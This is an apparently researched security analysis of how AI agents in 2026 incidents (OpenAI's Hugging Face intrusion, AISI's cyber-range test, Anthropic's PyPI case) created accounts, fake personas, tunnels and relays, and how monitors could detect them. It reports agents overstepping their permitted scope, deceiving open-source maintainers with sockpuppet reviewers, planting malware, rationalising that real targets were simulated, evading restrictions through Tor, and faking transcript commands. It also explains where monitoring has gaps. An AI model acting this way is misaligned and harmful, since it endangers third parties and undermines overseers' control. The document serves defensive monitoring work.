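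VPN software has to keep a list of the devices it admits, so Hugging Face could probably have seen the new entries as they appeared, but OpenAI could not have. A rule matching known suspicious machine names would have failed because the agents never reused a name. Counting new devices would have worked much better, because few companies add 181 machines in a weekend.

11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack, and that the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". That wording suggests that a signal may have waited for someone to return to work, although the company doesn't say so explicitly.

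An alert on new devices could have given responders time to remove the first sandbox before the agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July. Sources disagree on when that sandbox joined. Responders would have had almost 24 hours if it joined at 01:03 on 12 July, but less than two hours if it joined at 22:59 that day.

The alert would have come too late to prevent much of the rest. By the first enrolment, the agents already had full control of some production machines and a collection of working keys. They still needed a way past the network restrictions around the code repositories, which OpenAI says the VPN gave them. A prompt response to the new devices could have protected the repositories, but it would not have undone the earlier theft of credentials.

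Limiting the VPN key might have achieved more than any alert. Intelliway's account implies that the agents used the same key throughout. If so, a key that could enrol only one device, or only devices that an administrator then approved, would have stopped the enrolments at the first or second. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions for the five days, so the 181 enrolments would be about 1% of them. A security team could have checked each new device far more easily than thousands of database queries and file reads.

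### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI's investigation finally began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles that belonged to the package server. OpenAI says nothing at the time connected these calls to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion into its systems three days earlier, and OpenAI had contacted it on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data.

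The alert was triggered by what existing identities were doing, so it came before the agents created a new administrator account that day. Monitoring how identities are used can give an earlier warning than monitoring their creation, at least when the agents already hold credentials. But responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, gained full control of the machine running the package server and created the account at 16:48.

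The timing may have contributed. The alert arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in California. The network scan of 27 June was on a Saturday and the discovery of 5 July was on a Sunday, so all three of OpenAI's chances fell on weekends. Agents keep working through the weekend, so an alert does little good if nobody has authority to act on it until Monday.

OpenAI's timeline gives a creation time for only one account in this period, so about 21 of the 22 administrator accounts that responders removed on 20 July have no published creation date. METR describes the server of 6 July as freshly initialised, and the agents' first recorded administrator credential on it is the token they forged at 08:46 on 13 July, so most of the 22 accounts probably appeared after that. A few could be older, because OpenAI ran more than one such server.

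If that inference is right, an alert for new administrator accounts would have fired about 22 times in less than a week. If the first account appeared soon after the forged token, OpenAI could have learned of the problem about six days earlier than it did. The warning would still have come after Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but it could have protected OpenAI's own secrets, and Hugging Face might have learned sooner who had attacked it.

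The rule would have had to record each account when it was created. A daily comparison of user lists is simpler, but it misses any account that an agent creates and removes between checks. This risk is realistic because at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, agents deleted temporary workloads and storage they had set up in OpenAI's cloud. They left the account in place, but could presumably have deleted it too.

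Account-creation records also need protection from the agents. The 956 secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool, though OpenAI has not reported that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. An agent with administrator rights on the package server might be able to alter that server's logs, so a copy of every account-creation record should go to a separate system that the server's administrators cannot change.

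## Accounts and false personas opened at outside services

A company that runs its own package server can look up the server's users. But when an agent signs up for GitHub or an email service, the outside service holds the account records, and the agent's operator sees little more than web traffic leaving a machine. In July 2026, AISI and Anthropic each discovered that agents had opened such accounts during hacking tests. AISI found out through an alert about something else, and Anthropic by rereading old transcripts.

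### The AISI evaluation

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for hacking exercises. Agents running on seven models made 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments and retrieving a final flag.

AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure everything the models could do. The agents could therefore reach GitHub without breaking out of anything.

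The 10 runs that went out of bounds contained 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, a gap this extreme would occur by chance about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind. A prompt error also affected only some of the runs. The gap probably reflects a real difference between the models, but these problems weaken the evidence.

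None of these figures is a count of accounts. OpenAI lists two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of which combined the reuse of another agent's token with attempts at account recovery and sign-ups at DNS and tunnel providers. A single action could therefore include several new identities, and neither AISI's public summary nor OpenAI's gives a total.

### One run, several identities

Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, based on AISI's technical report. The agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the public internet for terms from the fictional range. Coincidental matches led it to two developers and a public software project unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install the project's next release, and that it could enter the range by getting its own code into that release. This approach is a *supply-chain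 attack*, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target trusts.

The agent needed a GitHub contributor account to open a *pull request*, a proposed code change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse. The change looked like an ordinary bug fix but concealed malicious code. The agent also used the account to comment on its own work, writing that it had done a quick self-review and believed the change was ready.

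The agent then approached the maintainers privately, emailing both of them under invented names and making five file transfers with invented senders. Two of the transfers carried malicious files, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened any of them. The invented names gave the agent a private channel and made it look as though more people were interested in the change. Some of the names may not have had accounts, since a file-transfer service might let a sender type any name. If so, even a complete record of new accounts would have left out some of the agent's personas.

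The personas may not all have been wholly invented. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, writes that the agent based its fake accounts on real people, whereas AISI and Gooding describe only fake or fabricated identities. The difference matters for detection because a real person may complain on discovering that somebody is using their name.

A GitHub user then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent replied from its contributor account that nothing in the code downloaded or executed anything. It then commented from a second GitHub account, posing as an independent developer who had read the code and found no malware. The agent planned to leave a few minutes between the two comments so that the second would seem like independent feedback, according to a diagram summarising its reasoning in the technical report (reproduced in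 Willison, 2026). The contributor account later thanked the reviewer account for its "independent verification".

The reviewer account gave the agent no new technical power, because the contributor account could already comment. It was useful only if the maintainer believed the two accounts belonged to different people. A monitor that ranks new identities by their permissions would have rated the reviewer account harmless.

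Sources differ on when this account appeared. SecurityBrief UK says the agent created it after the maintainer did not accept the change. The diagram shows the account's endorsement coming after the public warning, which fits the comment's denial that there is any malware. Gooding describes the agent creating multiple accounts while researching the maintainers. These reports are compatible if the agent opened the reviewer account early and saved it for later. In that case, an alert on the sign-up might have given AISI many hours to act before the endorsement, but if the agent opened the account only when it needed it, AISI would have had minutes.

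Once the warning was public, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the change history and said the malware had been left in by accident during development. According to AISI, it also considered adopting a new identity to continue. The maintainer would have had no reason to connect a new account to the malware. Closing the two existing accounts would therefore have stopped the agent only until it opened another, unless someone also stopped the run.

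GitHub suspended an account in a different Mythos 5 run, and the agent appealed while posing as a human, this time to the platform's staff instead of a maintainer. The published reports don't give the outcome of the appeal. According to Gooding, before the suspension, code that the agent had pushed ran in at least 53 containers (isolated software environments) that GitHub operates to update projects' dependencies. GitHub's software processed the files automatically, so the agent didn't have to persuade anyone to run the code. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers.

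### What raised the alarm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It later searched all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading.

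AISI has not reported any alarm raised by the sign-ups themselves. It had allowed tool downloads from GitHub, and filling in GitHub's registration form over an ordinary connection produces much the same traffic. If GitHub had not restricted the agent's connection, the agent would have had less reason to use Tor, and the alert might never have come.

AISI says that its general monitoring caught the traffic only after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. An alert on new outside accounts would have suited this test well. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and most free security tools don't require an account, so a sign-up would have had few innocent explanations. But the monitor would have needed to read the agent's commands or browser activity, because a list of the sites the agent contacted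 would have shown GitHub whether it downloaded a tool or opened an account.

The first person to object on GitHub was a student, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies as Sinan Can Demir of the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer that the pull request would install malware. Gooding reports that the user who gave the warning had noticed malicious instructions in a related bug report and tested the code in an isolated container. This briefly let the agent run commands there, but the agent did not escape or retrieve any credentials. The maintainer closed the pull request because it contained malware.

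AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching the code. The maintainer did refuse it, but had help from another person. Both could judge the contribution by reading and running it, without working out who had sent it. This seems a much stronger defence than checking whether a contributor looks genuine, although it depends on someone having the time. Gooding points out that an agent could repeat the same approach across many projects whose maintainers are already short of time. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

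### How far the test was to blame

In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt mistakenly put the agent's first target out of scope, so an agent that followed the prompt exactly had no permitted way to begin. This could explain why the agent started looking elsewhere, but not why it chose to deceive a stranger rather than report that the task was impossible.

The prompt was also incomplete. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not specify what they could use the internet for. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). AISI says earlier models that had been through alignment training had not clearly needed such instructions.

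Later simulations suggest that explicitly prohibiting internet access can greatly reduce attacks. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports AISI's results, which OpenAI published when it released the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, along with internet access that seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models made up the response to every command, so Astra could not reach a real network. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they prohibited it.

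A thirtyfold reduction from one added rule suggests that AISI might have prevented much of the July activity by stating the limits clearly. But Mythos 5 may respond differently to the same rule. Even at 0.4%, an operator should expect about 40 attacks in 10,000 such runs.

AISI also examined runs that it had selected as more likely to produce violations. Astra tried to ask permission in 81% of them, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If an operator lets agents request additions to a declared list, an agent that asks for a new account may treat an automatic acknowledgement as approval. The operator should therefore treat each request as refused until a person, or a rule that a person has written for that case, grants it.

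Astra created fake identities, among other things, in these simulations. The percentages count runs in which it attacked a project, not the identities it created, and each of those runs might have involved several accounts or none. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That comparison is also about attacks, so it does not show how often a model opens an account, or how often it does so without going on to attack.

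A count of simulated accounts would be of limited use, because the model playing GitHub decides whether a sign-up succeeds. The result shows what the agent is willing to try, but very little about what a real service would accept. The simulations do suggest that agents can be patient. Astra sometimes made legitimate contributions to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. An alert when the account first appears is most valuable in this situation, because the account's activity looks legitimate for a while afterwards.

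There is less evidence about ordinary office work. Gooding also describes a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Flags this serious were rare, at roughly one per 1,600 tasks, but the flagged behaviour included bypassing an application's access controls to create users directly in its database. Unrequested identities can therefore appear outside hacking tests.

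### Did the agent think the people were real?

AISI could not settle this question in August, when it described the evidence as mixed. On 23 October, it published a follow-up on how alignment failures had contributed to the incident (AISI, 2026). Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including by respecting limits.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether proceeding would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026).

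Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, the model's attack rate did not fall.

Mythos 5 also erred in only one direction, producing faulty arguments that its targets were simulated but never that they were real. If the model had just been confused, it would probably have made some errors in each direction. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

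In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). Three other models did so in between 0% and 13% of replays. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, not to runs from the start. In the July evaluation, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of runs.

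These experiments are limited because the targets in AISI's recreation really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were bad. The strongest evidence is therefore the contradiction between what the model said and what it did. If it sincerely believed that nobody could be hurt, it should have said so when the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other models, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

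This is a reason for defenders to give little weight to an agent's own explanation of a new account. A reviewer who reads in a transcript that the website is fictional might close the alert, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. The reviewer can test the explanation by checking whether the account exists on the real GitHub.

AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, but its list of publications included no such review as of 17 November. The main published analyses so far come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

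### A package on PyPI

Anthropic had found such accounts in its own tests before AISI's alert. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its models had also reached the internet during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so there were three incidents in total.

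One incident began when the agent Mythos 5 opened accounts during a test in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The agent found a document in which a fictional company told new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package by that name existed. The agent reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it.

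The agent needed an account to publish the package on PyPI, and an email address to open the account. The email provider required a phone number. The agent looked for a free phone number service but found none that worked, then tried several ways to get money for a paid one, which also failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that let it register, used the address to open a PyPI account and uploaded the package.

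The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent's code sent the company's credentials to a collection point the agent had set up, and the agent used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. The agent did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

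This agent needed only a plain account, because no person had to approve anything on PyPI. On GitHub, a maintainer had to approve the code, so the agent there invented people to persuade the maintainer. How much damage a new account can do therefore depends heavily on what the service lets newcomers do unsupervised. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which was quick by most standards but too late to protect the 15 systems.

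A monitor could have detected the sign-up before the PyPI account existed by noticing the search for a phone number, the attempts to get money or the registration with an email provider. Because the environment was supposed to be isolated, any successful connection to an outside website was a sign that something was wrong, even if the monitor did not recognise a sign-up. Anthropic says that checking the internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

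Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, the day after it started its review. The earliest dated from April, though Anthropic doesn't say when the PyPI upload took place. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the activity.

The agent's reasoning resembles what AISI later found in its experiments. Early in the run, the agent recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and called this "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for secure connections), although they were genuine. When automated scanners began installing the package, the agent thought they were part of the exercise.

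Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because its prompt had told the models they had no internet access. This is a reasonable defence of the agent's initial assumption but a less convincing explanation of what followed, since a simulated company would hardly require the agent to raise money for a phone number. Anthropic concedes that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour. The October experiments weaken the defence further, because the same model attacked even after the researchers told it that its target was real. But those experiments recreated a different task, so they cannot establish what the model would have done here with an accurate prompt.

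Anthropic reported six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate in AISI's test was far higher, at one in 12, but the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic searched for runs in which a model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test, and the six it reported are those in which the model also gained unauthorised access to somebody's systems. They would not include a run in which a model opened an email account and then gave up, so sign-ups may have been more common than these incidents.

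New accounts would also have been a poor indicator of the damage. Anthropic describes no sign-ups in the other two incidents, including the one whose impact it considers the most serious. In that incident, four runs of its model Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

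## Tunnels, DNS records and relays

An account at an outside service lets an agent act there, but it doesn't let people outside reach the machine the agent runs on. A tunnel makes that machine reachable, and agents can use DNS records and relays alongside it. Developers use all three for ordinary work, so the traces this activity leaves are often hard to interpret.

### How a tunnel gets through a firewall

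A firewall normally drops traffic that arrives uninvited but lets through replies to connections that began inside. To publish a program on a machine behind one, someone would normally have to ask an administrator to open a *port*, a numbered channel for network traffic. A tunnel makes this unnecessary:

1. A program on the private machine, such as a half-finished website, listens on a port that only this machine can reach.
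2. A tunnel program on the same machine connects to a tunnel provider, which the firewall allows.
3. The provider assigns a public address and links it to the open connection.
4. When somebody visits the address, the provider receives the request and passes it down that connection.
5. The tunnel program hands the request to the local program and sends the answer back the same way.

Opening a tunnel doesn't change the firewall's rules, so an administrator who reviews them will find nothing new. Elastic names three free tunnel services: Cloudflare's quick tunnels, ngrok and localhost.run. Localhost.run works over SSH, the standard program for remote logins, which most developers' machines already have, so a defender who looks only for newly installed tunnel software could miss it.

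Some programs accept requests from their own machine without a password. A tunnel can make outside requests look local, so it may expose such a program to anyone who has the tunnel's address.

### What a DNS record adds

A free tunnel address may change each time the tunnel restarts, but a DNS record can give the tunnel a lasting name. Some providers offer *dynamic DNS*, which updates the record automatically whenever the address changes.

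To reach a machine by name, a program sends the name to a *resolver*, a server that looks up addresses for other programs. The resolver gets the numerical address from the server responsible for the domain and keeps it for a period set in the record, which can be minutes or hours. Visitors may therefore keep arriving for a while after a defender deletes the record.

If an agent points a DNS record at a private machine behind a firewall, the name will resolve but the connection will still fail. The agent would also need a tunnel, or a machine that already has a public address.

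An NS record deserves more suspicion than other DNS records because it names the server that answers all queries about a domain, rather than giving the address of a single machine. Whoever runs that server chooses every answer and can create further names without registering them anywhere else. A monitor at the DNS provider would detect only the new NS record, however many names were created afterward.

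### How a relay differs

A tunnel brings outside requests to the agent's machine, whereas a relay sends the agent's own requests out from another machine. The agent can use a relay without a public address as long as it can reach the relay, which may be on a website the operator allows.

A relay doesn't always involve a new identity. At 18:24 UTC on 26 May, agents at OpenAI first used the company's existing package server to reach outside hosts. In July, agents had a public screenshot service load a web page, and they read the data from the image. Monitoring for new accounts and addresses would not have detected either relay.

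Agents can also combine relays and tunnels. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used the outside sandbox they had taken over as a relay and forwarded some requests through short-lived tunnels.

### What each leaves behind

The traces differ because the work happens in different places:

| | On the agent's machine | In network records | In DNS lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | A tunnel program or SSH client, often with the local port in its command | A lasting outbound connection to the provider, with visitors' requests inside it | The provider's name. The public tunnel address appears only if something on the network visits it |
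| DNS record | A command or script, or only a browser session | A short encrypted connection to the DNS provider | Nothing until someone looks up the new name |
| Relay | Commands that set up the relay, then ordinary web requests | Traffic to the relay's host but not to the final destination | The relay host's name. The relay looks up the final destination itself |

A company that checks its DNS records against a declared list would find a new name under its own domain, but would miss a quick tunnel, because the tunnel's name is under Cloudflare's domain.

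Process records can also be incomplete. In Elastic's case, the sensor recorded Cloudflare's tunnel program but not its command-line arguments, so Elastic could show a typical command but not which local port this one published.

DNS logs have a similar gap. On 12 July, agents began mapping Hugging Face's production database servers by sending name lookups through a relay inside encrypted web traffic. An ordinary DNS log on OpenAI's side would probably have contained none of those names.

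### The GPT-5.6 Sol run

An OpenAI post of 4 August describes one run in AISI's July evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds. The agent found a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public, and used it to check whether a machine in the simulated network was fetching updates from GitHub or a similar service. It also registered accounts with outside DNS and tunnel providers.

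The agent then ran a DNS server inside its test environment and made it public through a tunnel. The server held code meant to exploit a known flaw in software on the simulated network. The plan presumably required a lookup from the target to reach the server.

OpenAI confirms that the setup failed and that there is no evidence that any real resolver queried the server. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, which draws on AISI's technical report, explains that the server ran on a non-standard port. A DNS record can identify which server answers for a domain, but it can't specify a non-standard port for resolvers to use, so their queries would never have reached the server.

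According to iTnews, the agent registered with six providers and got past four CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to block automated programs. OpenAI's post mentions the registrations but not how many there were. If the agent opened one account at each provider, it created at least seven identities, counting the tunnel's public address.

Although the attack failed, the identities created for it were real. While the tunnel was open, anyone who found the address could access the exploit code on the public internet. OpenAI says the infrastructure was removed when the evaluation ended, but does not say whether that included the accounts.

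More than one model opened tunnels. iTnews reports that agents in four Mythos 5 runs also used them to expose attack tools running on their own machines. If AISI counted all four as out of bounds, agents opened tunnels in five of the ten out-of-bounds runs. That share is high, but ten runs of one unusual test are too few to generalise from. AISI's public summary does not include tunnels among the four most significant behaviours, and concentrates on the attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code.

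A tunnel was a much stronger warning sign in this test than it would be on a developer's laptop, because the agents did not need to publish anything to solve the task. However, the only alert AISI reports was for Tor traffic in a different run.

Blocking known tunnel providers might have helped, but an agent that tries six services may well find one that is missing from the blocklist. Allowing only the sites that supply the necessary tools would be safer. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges.

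### The relays of 26 May

OpenAI has published to-the-minute times for the relays its agents hosted on Hugging Face, so the relays are a good test of human review. The agents were looking for a particular file, and at 19:50 UTC they requested it from two Hugging Face datasets, using an identifier for the file's contents. They found six Hugging Face tokens that other people had exposed in public, and about an hour after the first request they had a relay.

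| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the first write |
|---|---|---:|
| 20:04 | Agents write a file to a Hugging Face repository | 0 |
| 20:15 | They ask Hugging Face to create a private dataset repository | 11 |
| 20:49 | They deploy a relay program | 45 |
| 20:53 | The relay answers successfully | 49 |
| 20:54 | They send a Google search through it | 50 |
| 21:07 | They request access to two restricted benchmark datasets | 63 |
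| 21:08 | They deploy a second relay under a different account | 64 |

The Google search was for the same file identifier. OpenAI does not explain why the agents needed a relay for it. They were already reaching the web through WebCache, OpenAI's centrally controlled service for fetching internet content, so perhaps WebCache would not pass a request to Google.

A reviewer who first noticed the relay when it was deployed would have had five minutes before the agents used it. Noticing the repository request would have given the reviewer 39 minutes, but the request was ambiguous because creating a dataset repository is normal on Hugging Face. The agents were using somebody else's token, which should have attracted attention.

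OpenAI's current rules would probably not have stopped the first relay. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface the activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss the alert. If both steps took the full time, an alert on the first write would have led to a pause at 21:04, 15 minutes after the first relay and four minutes before the second. An alert on the repository request would have led to a pause at 21:15, when both relays were already running.

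Responders could act faster than the rules require, but a person who has to open the run, understand it and decide what to do will struggle to finish in five minutes. An automatic rule would not have needed a person. OpenAI's timeline describes the first write as "logged via WebCache", so the request passed through a system the company controlled. WebCache could have refused requests to create repositories or programs while still letting agents read web pages.

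Such a rule has a drawback, because some research tasks legitimately upload data. But a list of approved websites would not be a good substitute. Hugging Face would probably be on the list because AI researchers often download from it, and the list alone would not distinguish a download from the deployment of a relay.

The second relay was harder to deal with because the agents deployed it through the first, so the request to create it would have seemed to Hugging Face to come from its own hosting service. The second relay also belonged to a different user and could have kept working if Hugging Face had suspended only the first account. Pausing the agents would have left both relays online, and OpenAI would have needed help from Hugging Face or the two account holders to remove them properly.

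Around this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board on the package server, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't describe what the team did next. OpenAI has found no evidence that the relays were connected with the July intrusion.

### The developer's laptop

OpenAI and AISI knew what they had asked their agents to do, but Elastic did not know what instructions had been given to the Claude Code session that opened a tunnel on a Mac on 23 July. It examined records of the programs that ran on the Mac, the files they changed and the addresses they contacted, and these support two very different explanations.

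The laptop had been triggering alerts for three days. On 20 July, Elastic's software began flagging VPN programs on it as malicious, although they were commercial tools with legitimate uses. On 21 July, a Python script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data rather than send it. The same day, a basic file utility wrote to the file where Claude Code keeps notes between sessions. Elastic suggests the agent may have been updating its own notes. On 22 July, the number of programs started by coding agents surged.

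The next day, a command repeatedly requested the login page at a localhost.run address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending. A similar command logged in at a Cloudflare quick-tunnel address and retrieved figures on spending and advertisements. Sessions in this period used a setting that let Claude Code work with fewer approval prompts.

The session also started Cloudflare's tunnel program to publish something running on the laptop. A copy of ngrok, a third tunnel service, appeared in the project folder. Finally, the session installed start-up entries to keep the tunnels and the application behind them running.

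#### Two explanations

The innocent explanation is that a developer had an advertising dashboard on the laptop and wanted to use it from elsewhere, so the agent published it, logged in to check that it worked and added a watchdog in case it stopped. The start-up entries fit this explanation. They all belonged to one application, and their names included "server", "ngrok", "tunnel" and "lhr", which appears just before the final dot in localhost.run's public addresses. The laptop was therefore probably running the localhost.run tunnel itself, with the agent logging in to its own application. The agent also searched for running processes, apparently to find related services rather than security software.

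The other explanation is that someone was using the agent to gain lasting access to the laptop or to an exposed service. Malware often contacts its controller repeatedly until it gets an answer, much as this command did. The session sent a password to an anonymous address that anybody could have set up. It also set the tunnels to survive a restart, which an intruder would want. The script contained a Russian word meaning "check", but this is very weak evidence of a foreign attacker because plenty of developers speak Russian.

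The dashboard seems the more likely explanation, mainly because the start-up entries link the tunnels to one application. This is still concerning, because an administration tool on a work laptop was open to the internet and its password appeared in commands that the security software recorded. Elastic recommends treating such cases as high severity even when they look like careless development rather than an attack.

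The telemetry alone can't settle the matter. Elastic's account doesn't include the session's transcript, which could have shown whether anybody asked for the tunnels, or any explanation from the developer of what the dashboard was for.

#### Seven alerts and no complete rule

Elastic's software raised several kinds of alert over the four days. The name of one alert rule refers to MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

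| Alert | What set it off | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | VPN programs, and later ngrok | Scanners often flag legitimate networking tools |
| Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection | A script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service | The developer was collecting figures |
| GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution | A coding agent started other programs | Coding agents do this constantly |
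| Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain | The session contacted a localhost.run address | It was testing the dashboard |
| Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service | Cloudflare's tunnel program contacted its provider | The developer wanted remote access |
| Persistence via GenAI Tool | The session installed start-up entries | The dashboard had to stay online |
| Process Discovery via Built-In Applications | The session searched for running processes | It was checking that services were up |

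Elastic says that "no single production rule owns the full sequence". Each rule covered one part of the activity. A network rule could flag a suspicious destination but could not determine whether the laptop itself had published that address. The persistence rule flagged a new start-up entry, but the entry's purpose was clear only when viewed alongside the tunnels. Elastic's analysts had to reconstruct the session to connect these events. They reached the laptop from two starting points, a domain's bad reputation and a group of related alerts.

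The chain of programs was also hard to follow. Claude Code usually started a shell, and the shell started everything else, so a rule that checked only a program's immediate parent would often have missed the agent. Some of the later ngrok activity appeared under launchd, which runs start-up entries on macOS, so the process record pointed to the operating system rather than to the session that had probably arranged it.

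A single rule for the whole sequence would miss an agent that opened a tunnel without logging in through it, or one that installed no start-up entry. Separate alerts for every step would catch more but bring back the problem of false alarms. For example, the rule for programs started by coding agents fires even when an agent runs `git status`, a harmless command that lists changed files.

Some normal behaviour looks more suspicious than that. Claude Code reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, which looks like credential theft but is documented. But on another machine, security software blocked an attempt by the coding agent Cursor to dump decrypted contents of the same kind of store. An analyst who closes every alert involving a trusted coding agent would have dismissed both cases.

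A declared list would have made the activity on the laptop much easier to judge. If the developer had approved one Cloudflare tunnel to the dashboard for an afternoon, the quick tunnel would have matched the list, but the other tunnel services and the start-up entries would not have. An analyst could then have asked the developer about those additions without first deciding whether the whole session was an attack.

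## How new identities can be monitored

Elastic's analysts struggled to judge the activity on the developer's laptop because they had records of its programs and connections but no transcript of the session. A company that runs its own agents can read their commands and reasoning, check these against its servers' user lists, and watch the inbox where outside services send confirmation messages. None of these sources covers every kind of identity, and some reveal a new one only after the agent has used it.

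### Where to look

The table compares six places where a new identity can leave a trace. The times assume that somebody has already set up the monitoring.

| Where to look | Account | Token | Enrolled device | DNS record | Tunnel | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and reasoning | The sign-up and often its purpose | The request and often its purpose | The enrolment command | The requested change | The command and the address it returned | Before or during creation, if a monitor reads them live |
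| Processes on the machine | A sign-up by command, but rarely one in a browser | The program that requested it | VPN software starting | A DNS tool, if the agent used one | The tunnel program | Seconds |
| Outbound traffic and DNS queries | A visit to the service | Usually nothing distinctive | A connection to the VPN service | A visit to the DNS provider | A long connection to the tunnel provider | Seconds to minutes |
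| The organisation's own logs | Name, rights and creator, for internal accounts | Permissions and expiry, if the issuer logs them | Device name and the key that admitted it | New names under its own domains | Usually nothing | Seconds to minutes |
| Inbox for verification mail | The service and the address used | Sometimes a notice of a new key | Sometimes a notice of a new device | Confirmation of a new domain | Only if the provider requires an account | Usually minutes |
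| The outside service | Full sign-up record | Full record of tokens it issued | Full record, if it runs the VPN | Full record | Full record | At once for the service, possibly never for the operator |

Tool calls are the only source that lets a monitor act before the identity exists, because the software that runs the agent's commands can hold them for review. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews commands that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested.

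The agent's reasoning can also reveal what an account is for. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But some agents in the July attack experimented with faking the commands in their transcripts, so a defender needs at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't write.

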